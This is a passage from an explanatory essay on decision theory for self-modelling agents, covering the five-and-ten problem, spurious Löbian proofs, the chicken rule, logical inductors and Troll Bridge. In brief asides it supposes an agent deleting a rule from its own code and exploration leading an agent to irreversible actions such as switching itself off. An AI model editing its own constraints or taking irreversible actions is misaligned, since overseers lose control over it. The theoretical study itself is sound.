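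Hayes asked what the proofs were for. He said that people have intuitions about tables, chairs and liquids, but none about the technical notions in Sandewall's descriptions. Sandewall answered that he wanted to model physical systems for design, not to explain common sense. His group was working on unmanned aircraft, and control engineers routinely use the notion of a state without appealing to intuition. For that purpose, his method is clearly better than adding another test story. But to know whether a result transfers, the engineer must still find out whether the aircraft and its surroundings belong to the class that the proof covers.

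### The state of the frame problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the narrow, technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved". Its standard for a full solution is high, since the solution must also handle simultaneous actions, uncertain effects, continuous change and indirect consequences. Shanahan wrote both the entry and one of the main books on the solutions, so he is not a neutral judge, but he also cites Reiter and Lifschitz in support. The gun story has become a standard illustration. *A Probabilistic Extension of Action Language BC+* (2018) uses a version with two slightly deaf turkeys, where a shot normally kills the fat one with probability 0.9 and the slim one with probability 0.6.

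These solutions help people who describe actions in logic, a narrower group than the word "solved" may suggest. According to the encyclopedia entry, the logical frame problem doesn't come up in the daily work of researchers who build robots without such descriptions, so they have no use for its solution.

Philosophers took over the name "frame problem" for the harder question of how an agent can know that it has revised every belief that needs revising after an action. Suppose a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard. It must update its belief about where the cup is, and it can leave alone its beliefs about the teapot and the temperature. But if a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A successor state axiom for the spoon would handle this case, but only if someone had thought of spoons in cups beforehand. The gun story offers little help with this question because it has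 only two properties and three actions, and its description already settles what is relevant.

Even the assumption that most things stay the same depends on the choice of properties. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this by calling a particle a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is switched on. Turning the refrigerator off then changes a property of every particle in the universe. A logician can express this change in a single formula, so it doesn't block the technical solutions. But "most actions leave most things unchanged" is true only if we leave out properties like being a fridgeon, and nothing in the logic justifies leaving them out. The person who writes the axioms has to choose the properties, as Hanks and McDermott did when they described their world by whether a person is alive and whether a gun is loaded.

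## The five-and-ten problem and knowledge of one's own choice

In the Yale shooting problem, the logics failed to reach a conclusion that everyone accepts. In the five-and-ten problem, everything the agent proves is true, yet it still takes the five-dollar bill. Demski and Garrabrant show this with two short programs, one for the agent and one for the universe. Slightly reworded, they are:

```
Agent A():
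    for a long time, look for proofs of sentences of the form
        (A() = 5 → U() = x)  and  (A() = 10 → U() = y)
    if one of them has x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

Universe U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5
```

The arrow means "if … then", and *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. Both programs can refer to their own code and to each other's, using a standard technique called quining. The universe pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent looks for a proof that 5 is the better choice and takes 10 if it doesn't find one. If the search goes on for long enough, the agent finds such a proof, even though 5 isn't better.

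### Agents that search for proofs

The problem grew out of discussions on the web forum LessWrong about what it means to say that a deterministic program "could" have acted differently. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, described an agent that knows its own code and the world's. It collects proofs of sentences of the form "if I do *a*, the payoff is *u*", up to some maximum proof length. Then it takes the action with the highest payoff it has found.

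The agent will take only one action, so most of these sentences have a false "if" part, and in formal logic anything follows from a falsehood. Slepnev argued that this does no harm, because if the agent could prove that it won't take some action, it could also prove that the action pays a million. It would then take the action, and the proof would have been wrong.

This argument assumes that the agent collects every proof up to the limit before it chooses. But the right limit depends on the world, and an agent with no limit has to stop at some proof and act on it. Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that it might stop at a bad one. Slepnev (2012) then constructed a case in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which these agents were meant to make precise.) The world pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. A second program gives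 the agent a proof that action 1 is best. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid, does action 1 and gets 5. So even a program that supplies only valid proofs can lead an agent to the worse action.

### Deriving the bad proof

Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, the universe pays 5, and if the agent takes 10, the universe pays 0". As before, □P means that P is provable. The derivation for Demski and Garrabrant's agent goes like this:

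1. Suppose □P.
2. Then the agent finds a proof with *x* = 5 and *y* = 0. Since 5 > 0, it takes 5.
3. The universe pays 5 when the agent takes 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent takes 5, so "the agent takes 10" is false. A false statement implies anything, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So P is true. (From 3 and 4)
6. Steps 1 to 5 rely only on logic and the code of the two programs, so the proof system can carry them out itself. It therefore proves □P → P.
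7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
8. The agent finds the proof of P and takes 5.

Step 4 is valid because of how logicians define "if F, then G". The sentence is false only when F is true and G is false, so it is true whenever F is false. Since the agent doesn't take 10, it is true that if it takes 10 it gets 0, and also true that if it takes 10 it gets a million. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P a spurious proof, meaning a valid proof that an action has a bad result, whose conclusion is true only because the agent doesn't take that action.

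By reading the universe's code, the agent can also prove the correct sentence, that taking 10 pays 10. The two sentences about taking 10 don't contradict each other, and together they imply that the agent doesn't take 10.

Steps 1 to 5 show only that a proof of P would make P true. Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. A LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, isolates this part of the argument with an even simpler agent, which can either drink coffee (worth 1) or kill itself (worth −100). The agent kills itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise drinks coffee. A proof that it will kill itself would make it do so. By Löb's theorem, there is therefore such a proof, and the agent kills itself regardless of the payoffs.

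### Which details matter

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by writing an agent that takes 5 if it proves 5 is better, and otherwise takes 10 by default. If we swap the two bills in the agent's code, the same derivation makes it take 10, for an equally bad reason.

In the discussion under *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), an online version of this material, several readers asked why Löb's theorem doesn't also work in favour of 10 in the original program. Let Q be the sentence that taking 10 pays 10 and taking 5 pays 0. A proof of Q would lead the agent to take 10 only if there were no proof in favour of 5. Proofs of both kinds would make the system inconsistent, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. So the system can't prove □Q → Q the way it proves □P → P.

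A fairer agent would look for any proof that compares the two bills and take whichever bill the proof ranks higher. Its choice depends on the order of its search. If it tries short proofs first, it takes 10, because the correct comparison needs only a few steps. But a spurious proof can skip most of the universe's code, which a correct proof has to work through. Slepnev imagined a world that does a long and complicated calculation before it pays 10. This makes the correct proof much longer but leaves the spurious one about the same length, so the agent may find the spurious one first. If the calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead, the agent might make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

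Demski says that people who build theorem provers usually treat proofs as a fixed set to search through, and don't think about how the order of the search could affect which theorems are true. The order can affect this when the theorems are about the searcher's own behaviour.

Searching longer makes this agent do worse, because it takes the 10 by default if it gives up early.

### Playing chicken

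Vladimir Nesov proposed the best-known repair. The agent first checks whether it can prove that it will *not* take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. People on the forum call this "playing chicken with the universe".

To see why the new rule works, suppose the system proved that taking 10 pays 0. Since it also proves that taking 10 pays 10, it would prove that the agent doesn't take 10. Under the rule, the agent would take 10, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system can't do that, so there is no proof that taking 10 pays 0, and the agent correctly compares 5 with 10. The agent never has to use the rule, because having it in the program is enough to block the spurious proof.

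Checking all possible proofs requires an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any sentence is provable. Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) gives a version for ordinary computers. Suppose the correct sentences about payoffs have proofs of length at most *L*. If a spurious sentence also had a proof that short, the agent could combine it with the correct one to prove that it won't do the action, and this proof would be only slightly longer than 2*L*. The agent therefore only needs to apply the rule to proofs up to about that length.

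The drawback is that the programmer must know *L*. A reader also pointed out that the length of this check is part of the agent's own code, so increasing it might lengthen the correct proofs too. Nesov agreed that this could happen in some designs.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, finds the rule unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and might delete the rule if it could rewrite its code, but also proves that a large class of agents needs something like it. These agents have an oracle, go through the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order, and record the first payoff they can prove.

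Suppose such an agent first tries the payoff 5 for taking 5 and the payoff 0 for taking 10. If it could prove that it won't take 10, it could also prove that taking 10 pays 0, so it would record payoffs of 5 and 0 and take 5. By Löb's theorem, it does record these payoffs and take 5.

Benson-Tilsen shows that the agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and on the first payoff it tries for each action. To guarantee the best choice whatever the true payoffs are, the agent must start with the highest possible payoff, or an impossibly high one, for every action. This amounts to playing chicken, because a proof that the agent will avoid an action would make that action look as good as possible, and the agent would then favor it.

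Another LessWrong post, *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*, calls the rule a hack. The post describes an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it. From a scan of the agent's brain, we might prove that it will picture 5 without first proving that it will choose 5. If it chose 10, it would have pictured 10, which contradicts what we have proved, so we can again prove anything about choosing 10.

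This objection fails against an agent with an oracle. If choosing 10 contradicts something provable, then it is also provable that the agent doesn't choose 10, and the rule applies. But the objection is serious for agents with limited searches, which may not find that second proof. Garrabrant makes a similar point about a theorem prover that picks its theorems haphazardly. Such a prover might never prove "I take 5" but still prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", and use that to complete the Löbian argument.

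### Other repairs and what they cost

The agent can also look for the highest payoff it can prove for any action, as Slepnev's first agent did, instead of acting on the first comparison it finds. Demski considers this a pretty good tool for agents that reason by proofs, but says it fails in another toy problem, Troll Bridge.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a related failure. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the counting numbers, is consistent, and 0 if it isn't. Action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that action 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Hardly any mathematician doubts that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 looks better.

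Suppose the agent does action 1. It must have found a proof that action 1 pays 10. Peano arithmetic can prove that the agent found this proof and acted on it, so Peano arithmetic has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, and if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, action 1 pays 0. All this reasoning can be done within Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves "if the agent does action 1, it gets 0". The agent does action 2 and gets 5.

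The example also counts against detecting bad conditionals by rejecting those whose shortest proof first shows that the "if" part is false. Here Peano arithmetic can't prove that the agent won't do action 1, because if it could, it could also prove that action 1 yields 10, and the agent would then do action 1. So the bad conditional doesn't depend on a proof that its "if" part is false, but it still gives the wrong value for action 1.

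Another option is to avoid comparing actions. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, considers an agent that acts as soon as it can prove that some action yields at least a fixed amount, say 7. Offered the two bills, this agent takes the ten. It needs only one conditional, about the action it actually takes, so the "if" part of that conditional is true. But somebody has to set the amount in advance, and if they set it at 4, the agent may take the five.

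Fallenstein also considers agents that have a fallback action and do something else only if they can prove that it yields more. These agents again compare actions, so the problem returns. Demski and Garrabrant's agent is of this type, and its fallback is to take the 10.

Finally, a programmer can separate the agent from the world by hand. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes an agent that considers altered copies of itself, one that takes 5 and one that takes 10, and calculates how much each would get. Neither calculation starts from a false assumption, so the agent takes 10. A commenter objected that this brings back the barrier between agent and world, which makes the agent dualistic again.

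This does no harm with the two bills, because the world contains only one agent and we know where it is. Garrabrant gives an example where it would do harm. The agent has a twin with the same code and the same choice, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Suppose both would take 5, and the programmer has treated the twin as part of the world. When the agent considers a copy of itself that takes 10, the twin still takes 5, so the copy gets nothing. The agent concludes that it should take 5, although each would get 10 if both took 10. Benson-Tilsen rejects this kind of repair for a similar reason, because the research was meant to explain how an agent could recognize its own copies by reasoning.

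### Objections to the argument

Another LessWrong post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, disputes step 2 of the derivation. Even if P is provable, the agent might find a proof in favour of 10 first and stop there. To know that it will take 5, it would have to prove that no such proof comes first, which it can't do. The step would be valid for an agent that ignored every sentence except P, but an agent that looks only for one arbitrary sentence is too peculiar for its failure to be very interesting.

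The objection is correct about agents that act on the first comparison they find. Benson-Tilsen marks the corresponding steps in another version of the derivation as doubtful, because they require the agent to know a lot about the order of its search. But Demski and Garrabrant's agent ignores any proof in favour of 10 and takes 5 if it finds any proof in favour of 5, so the order doesn't matter. Its design isn't very unusual, since it follows a default unless it can prove that another action is better.

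Another objection is that a real search is finite, whereas Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length. A limit on the search does protect the agent, but only if it is short enough, because Andrew Critch has worked out a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. A short limit isn't much of a safeguard in general, since an agent that has to find correct proofs about a complicated world needs a long search. The objection doesn't apply to Slepnev's example with the two programs, because the adviser searches without a limit. It will eventually reach the proof, since Löb's theorem guarantees that one exists and every proof is finite.

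Some readers think the agent is just badly written. Ian Televan, in the discussion under *Decision Theory*, pointed out that the program was never designed to calculate the best action, so its failure to find that action is no surprise. Demski replied that the program is still supposed to do well, that someone who didn't know about spurious proofs could easily write it, and that people had once seriously proposed something like it.

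A stronger reply is that agents without this program's flaws fail in the same way. Benson-Tilsen's agents have no default action and an oracle that never misses a proof, and some of them still take the five. So the spurious proof is not an artefact of Demski and Garrabrant's program, although the program's preference for 5 is. Hanks and McDermott made the same kind of check when they repeated the gun story in three logics.

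### Why "if" is not enough

These agents all use the "if" of formal logic to express the consequences of actions. To choose between the bills, an agent needs to know what would happen if it took each one. The statement "If the agent takes 10, the universe pays 0" is a poor guide to that, because it is true of any agent that doesn't take 10, however much money is on offer. The puzzle is useful for diagnosis because we can trace the failure to the assumption that such a provable conditional describes what an action would cause.

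*Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* accepts this diagnosis and concludes that the bug is quite specific and not hard to avoid. That is true for the two bills, since several of the repairs avoid it. But each of them restricts what the agent can prove about its own choice, gives up comparing actions, or relies on a programmer to mark the boundary between the agent and the world. None of them explains in general what it means for an action the agent won't take to have a consequence.

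The LessWrong wiki's entry *5-and-10* includes an informal version of the problem that doesn't use Löb's theorem. The agent supposes that it will take the five. It knows that it always takes the larger sum, so it infers that five dollars is more than ten, and takes the five. This agent mistakenly treats its own supposed choice as evidence about the value of the bills, much like the error in the logics in the gun story.

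People don't have this trouble. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows they will take the ten and wonders what would have to be true for them to take the five. This person might think, "I'd have to be blind!" The thought is absurd but harmless, because taking the five still looks bad. The formal agent makes an equally absurd prediction about the ten, so it never learns that it should take the ten.

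Demski and Garrabrant study the problem because people constantly compare actions they won't take, and nobody has a satisfactory formal account of how to do this. They don't expect future machines to be unable to choose between two bills. The problem looks easy to us partly because we see it from outside. When we ask which program would do best in the agent's place, we have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and they consider making that division most of the work of solving the problem.

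*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes the same failure in agents that reason with probabilities rather than proofs.

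## Whether the puzzles survive when agents reason with probabilities

A common objection to the five-and-ten problem is that it arises only because the agent reasons by formal proof, and that a little doubt about what it will do would remove the problem. Real agents rarely choose by searching for proofs, and even a robot that knew its own program perfectly would be unsure whether its hardware would run that program correctly. One way to test the objection is to pose the puzzle again for agents that reason with probabilities.

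### Dividing by the probability of one's own action

To find the expected utility of an action, an agent needs the probability of each outcome given that action. The standard definition is:

$$P(o \mid a) = \frac{P(o \text{ and } a)}{P(a)}$$

If the agent is certain that it won't take the ten, then *P*(*a*) is 0 for that action and the numerator is also 0, so the fraction is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant point out that under ordinary probability theory, any agent that knows its own program has this problem, because the theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including truths about what a program will do.

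With a little doubt the division works, but the answer can be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent at a fork that almost always goes left. It might go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but then it would be insane, which would have other bad consequences. Here are some invented numbers. The left path is worth 5, and the right path is worth 10 to an agent in working order. A damaged agent goes right and walks off a cliff, which is worth −100. The chance of damage is one in a million, and an undamaged agent always goes left. Then:

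$$EU(\text{right}) = \frac{0.000001 \times (-100)}{0.000001} = -100$$

So the agent goes left and gets 5. Its arithmetic is correct, since it really does go right only when it is damaged. But it avoids going right when undamaged only because it expects a terrible result, and it expects that result because it goes right only when damaged. Even if the chance of damage is one in a billion, the expected value of going right is still −100, because the probability cancels out.

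The agent could avoid this by not treating its own action as evidence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes this option, which uses Pearl's notion of an intervention. The agent imagines that someone sets its action to "right" from outside and leaves everything else as it was. The chance of damage stays at one in a million, and going right is worth just under 10. Meulemans and colleagues nevertheless build their own theory on ordinary conditioning, for two reasons. An agent that treats its choice as evidence can cooperate with a copy of itself, and current predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for interventions.

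They do require what they call a grain of uncertainty, which means the agent must give every possible history a probability above zero. The agent can easily meet this condition by giving some probability to the hypothesis that everything, including its own behaviour, is random. But this only guarantees that the fraction has a value. If the agent goes right only under that hypothesis, it will predict that anything may happen when it goes right, however much it knows about the path.

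Doubt about which problem it faces doesn't help the agent much either. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, and has a spurious proof that the ten pays nothing in that problem. Even if it values both bills correctly in the other 5% of cases, it values the ten at 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and the five at 5, so it still takes the five.

### Acting at random in order to learn

An agent can also make sure that it sometimes takes each action by acting at random with some small probability ε, a method called epsilon-exploration. Suppose the agent at the fork goes right at random on 1% of its trips. Healthy trips to the right then outnumber damaged ones by 10,000 to 1. This raises the expected utility of going right from −100 to about 9.99, so the agent starts going right on purpose.

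This works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could conclude that the right path is fine during exploration and keep its old opinion about the path at all other times. One way to prevent this is to have the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which action it will take. This is the "playing chicken with the universe" rule, with "too sure" in place of "can prove".

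Exploration can be dangerous, since an agent that tries everything will eventually try something irreversible, such as switching itself off. In the discussion under *Decision Theory*, the online version of Demski and Garrabrant's survey, a reader suggested making the probability of exploring infinitely small, so that the agent never actually explores but the fraction still has a value. Garrabrant replied that this amounts to giving the agent private random bits and promising that they affect nothing else. The programmer has again separated the agent from its environment by hand.

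An agent can learn the wrong lesson from exploring, even when exploring is safe and loses it little. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an explorer who applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's program, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. A theft that results from a rare random choice may do the applicant little harm, because the interviewer may not foresee it or may see no point in punishing a one-off theft. The explorer learns from such thefts that stealing is worthwhile. But if it makes stealing its policy, the interviewer will see this and won't hire it. The explorer has accurate data about what happens when it steals unpredictably, but it needs to know what happens when it is the kind of agent that steals.

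### Prices for unproved sentences

So far the agents have been unsure about their hardware or their dice. They can also be unsure about what follows logically from what they know. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains the difference with a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. If the output depends on a coin toss we didn't see, we have to look at the coin. If it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd, we only have to think for longer. Probability theory doesn't allow the second kind of doubt. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, and a statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

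Their alternative treats beliefs as prices in a market. Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 50%. Each day a theorem prover adds to its list of proved sentences, the market sets new prices, and traders buy and sell. A trader is any strategy that a computer can work out reasonably fast (in polynomial time). A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A market that no such trader can exploit is a *logical inductor*, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can run one.

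A market in logical sentences needs a way to value shares in sentences that the theorem prover hasn't proved or refuted. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if shares paid out only on proof, their prices would reflect only whether the sentences are provable. Logical induction instead assesses a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that fits what the theorem prover has established so far. Even sentences that nobody can prove or refute can therefore have sensible prices.

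Many good properties follow from this one requirement. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 30 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 30 and sell at 60 forever, so every price in a logical inductor must settle. If nobody has a quick way to predict the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If a fast program prints only theorems, the market eventually prices them near $1 long before they are proved.

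The market can also handle sentences about its own prices. One such sentence is true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents. Traders would profit by buying if the price were clearly below 50 cents, since the sentence would then be true, and by selling if it were clearly above. Over a long series of such sentences, the price gets so close to 50 cents that traders can't reliably predict which side it will fall on.

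Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe a property that bears directly on Löb's theorem. Although a formal system can't express general trust in its own proofs, a logical inductor can have a version of such trust in itself:

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

In words, if the reasoner learns that it will later give φ a probability above *p*, it now gives φ a probability of about *p* or more. The formula is slightly too strong, because it fails for a sentence that is true only if its later probability is below *p*. A reasoner that learns the later probability is above *p* knows that the sentence is false and should give it a probability near 0. The actual theorem avoids this by letting the present reasoner see its later probabilities only approximately.

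This kind of self-trust is an advance over proof-based reasoning. But Garrabrant and colleagues proved these properties only for the long run, with weak guarantees about how long that is. They also say that their algorithm is wasteful, that it isn't a method for making decisions, and that it may not have good beliefs about what would follow from something logically impossible. An agent that can prove what it will do needs such beliefs to evaluate its other options, because its taking any of them is logically impossible.

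### Decisions based on the market

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant gives a logical inductor to an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly. The agent takes the five if the inductor assigns it a higher expected payoff than the ten, and otherwise takes the ten. For some logical inductors, the agent takes the five forever instead of learning to take the ten.

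Suppose one trader begins with most of the money. It bets that the agent will get 5 if it takes the five and nothing if it takes the ten. These are conditional bets, which are called off if the condition is false, like a bet on a cancelled race. Because this trader is rich, its bets set the prices. The agent looks at the prices and takes the five. The trader's bets about the five were accurate and its bets about the ten are void, so it loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. The spurious price is like the spurious proof in that the agent's choice removes the evidence that would correct the error.

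Garrabrant showed only that such a market exists, and most markets may not be like this. A commenter suggested that the approximation causes the problem, since agents with an oracle for proofs can avoid it. Sam Eisenstat, who worked on the same questions, agreed that an agent would take the ten if its market gave probability 1 to everything already proved and respected simple logical relations between sentences. But the two bills were only an illustration. The market is meant for decisions where the agent can't prove the payoffs in time and has to learn them from experience, and the agent has no experience of actions it never takes.

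Exploration solves this version. An agent that takes each bill at least occasionally will come to take the ten almost always. Garrabrant then changes the payoffs so that the agent also gets a bonus of up to 100, in proportion to the probability that its own market gives to its taking the five. Suppose it explores 1% of the time:

| The agent's habit | Payoff when it follows the habit | Payoff when it explores |
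|---|---|---|
| Takes the five | 5 + 99 = 104 | 10 + 99 = 109 |
| Takes the ten | 10 + 1 = 11 | 5 + 1 = 6 |

Whatever its habit, the agent finds that taking the ten pays 5 more than taking the five, so it settles on the ten and earns 11 a round. A habit of taking the five would earn it 104. The agent's exploration is unpredictable to the market, so a random choice never changes the bonus, but a change of habit does. This is a numerical version of the security guard's mistake.

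The other obstacle in Garrabrant's title arises when an agent has learned too much. A fair coin sets a bit to 0 or 1, which the agent sees but a powerful predictor doesn't. When the bit is 1, the agent gets an extra 100 if the predictor expects that it would have taken the five on a 0. The best plan is to take the ten on a 1 and the five on a 0, for an average of (110 + 5)/2 = 57.5. But an agent that has seen a 0 gains nothing by taking the five, so it takes the ten, and its average is 10. An ordinary Bayesian agent could return to its beliefs from before it saw the bit and follow the plan that looked best then. Nobody knows how to do this with a logical inductor, whose early beliefs are those of a reasoner that hasn't thought for long.

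### Agents inside their own hypotheses

Another line of research tries to repair AIXI's inability to model itself. It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult it. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, defines its questions as having the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than *p*?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. (For programs that might never halt, the definition also assigns the missing probability to one output or the other.)

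The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. A program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0. If it were below, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability is exactly one half, and the oracle answers yes half the time. Much the same happens to the sentence whose price settles at 50 cents.

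An agent and its world can now both be programs with access to the same oracle, so the agent can include itself among its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues use this to build agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. They prove that the predictions converge on the truth, even when several such agents predict one another. Kusum shows that a predictor of this type can also learn a pattern that covers only part of a sequence. If every second bit repeats the bit before it and the other bits follow no computable rule, the predictor still learns to predict the repeats. The predictor inside the original AIXI can fail to do this.

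These theorems cover predictions of what actually happens, but the five-and-ten problem concerns predictions about actions the agent doesn't take. Meulemans and colleagues found this gap in their own framework. Some of their agents plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on self-prediction for the rest. Earlier researchers had conjectured that, for all reasonable sets of hypotheses, such an agent would end up acting as well as one that planned without limit. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this by constructing a computable environment and a simplicity-based prior with which the agent never reaches the policy that is best by its own beliefs, even though the truth is among its hypotheses. Like the market with one rich trader, this case was specially built, so it doesn't show how often the failure would occur.

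Reflective oracles can at least be approximated. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the version of AIXI that uses them an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, because a program that runs for long enough can approximate its behaviour ever more closely. The paper also describes the agent's unlimited computing power as a serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat a chance to improve itself.

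### Troll Bridge

Eisenstat devised a case in which the repairs cause the trouble. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, −10 for being blown up, and 0 for staying off the bridge.

In the proof version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, a design that avoids the spurious proofs about the two bills. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument resembles the one about the bills:

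1. Suppose □C, and suppose that the agent crosses.
2. The agent can prove that staying off pays 0, so it crosses only if it has also proved that crossing pays 0 or 10.
3. Peano arithmetic therefore proves two different payoffs for crossing, and so proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. But the agent does cross, and Peano arithmetic can prove this too by tracing the program. So Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.
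5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if □C, then C. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves C.

If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof of C and stays off the bridge. That choice is understandable, because the agent acts only on proof and can't prove that its own logic is consistent. It is odder that it is certain the bridge would blow up, when it ought to be unsure.

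Probabilities ought to help here, since an agent that can weigh risks could accept a small risk. Suppose the agent gives probability 1 to whatever is provable and 0 to whatever is refutable. It also follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if its probability of crossing is 0 and stay off if its probability of staying off is 0. Otherwise it picks the action with the higher expected utility and stays off in a tie. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

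Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10. Then the agent is certain of it, and staying off looks better. It would cross only because of the chicken rule, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would yield −10. So if it is provable that crossing yields −10, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, so the agent stays off the bridge.

This time the choice is plainly bad. An agent that saw a 1% risk of crossing for the wrong reason would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8. If the agent in the puzzle ever crossed because it expected to gain, the troll would let it pass. Even if the explosion meant a loss of only a millionth of a unit, the agent would still refuse, because it isn't weighing a risk.

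Exploration doesn't help the agent if the troll counts a random crossing as a dumb one. Once crossing is provably bad, the agent would cross only by exploring or by playing chicken, and the troll punishes both, so the same argument applies. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 in every round, then find the Löbian proof and never deliberately cross again.

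### Whether the agent is right to refuse

Some readers think the agent's reasoning is sane. An agent that crosses only if it can prove that crossing is safe would first have to prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it could do that only if it were inconsistent, in which case the bridge would blow up. So someone who had read the agent's program and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion.

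That is a good defence of the agent in the proof version, but a much weaker one of the agent with probabilities, which was supposed to be able to take a calculated risk. Demski compares this agent to a chess player who sees that giving up the queen would force checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players give up their queen, that a bad player would bungle the next moves, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail. An onlooker who hasn't worked out the position might reasonably think so, but the player is supposed to be working it out and instead treats the move as evidence of their own incompetence. The agent at the fork does the same when it takes going right as a sign that its circuits are damaged.

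The troll may also be unfair. It punishes the agent's reasons as well as its action, and we change its rule to suit the agent. For instance, if we rewrite the probabilistic agent to cross when there is a tie, the argument fails until we tell the troll to blow up the bridge after a tie. Designing a different troll for every agent can show that no version of the chicken rule is safe everywhere, but it gives little reason to expect the problem in practice. Demski grants that such cases aren't high on his list of concerns, and uses the bridge to test theories of counterfactuals.

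Unfairness explains only part of the result, though. An ordinary learning agent explores but never reasons about its own program. A troll that blows up the bridge whenever this agent explores may keep it from ever learning to cross. But if the agent starts out optimistic, it crosses on purpose, finds that the bridge holds, and keeps crossing. The agent that respects proofs refuses to cross however optimistic it is at first. It fails because it combines the chicken rule with treating "if I cross, I get −10" as a forecast, and dropping the rule would bring back the spurious proofs about the two bills.

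### Which puzzles remain

The objection that uncertainty dissolves the puzzles holds for paradoxes of self-prediction. If a program does the opposite of whatever an oracle predicts, an oracle that must answer yes or no faces a contradiction, but one that may randomize can avoid it by answering at random. Löb's theorem also becomes less of an obstacle to trusting one's own reasoning, because a logical inductor can expect its later beliefs to be better than its present ones.

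The five-and-ten problem changes form when agents reason with probabilities. Instead of a proof that the ten is worthless, the agent has a price or conditional probability that no experience corrects. Exploration supplies the missing data when the choice comes up often, mistakes are tolerable, and a random act has the same results as a deliberate one. In the security guard's case, random and deliberate acts have different results, so more exploration can't fix the problem.

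The Löbian argument in Troll Bridge still works when agents reason with probabilities, but only for agents that combine self-knowledge, respect for proofs and something like the chicken rule. Most learning systems don't choose this way, so the problem is more useful as evidence against a theory of rational choice than as a forecast of how such systems will fail. At the fork, by contrast, an agent can go wrong with only a conditional probability and an accurate belief about its own habits.

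## Newcomb-like problems and being predicted

The interviewer who reads an applicant's program and the troll who punishes dumb crossings both respond to how an agent decides. A decision is Newcomb-like if something in the environment predicts, copies or resembles the agent. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the original case, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. It is named after the physicist William Newcomb.

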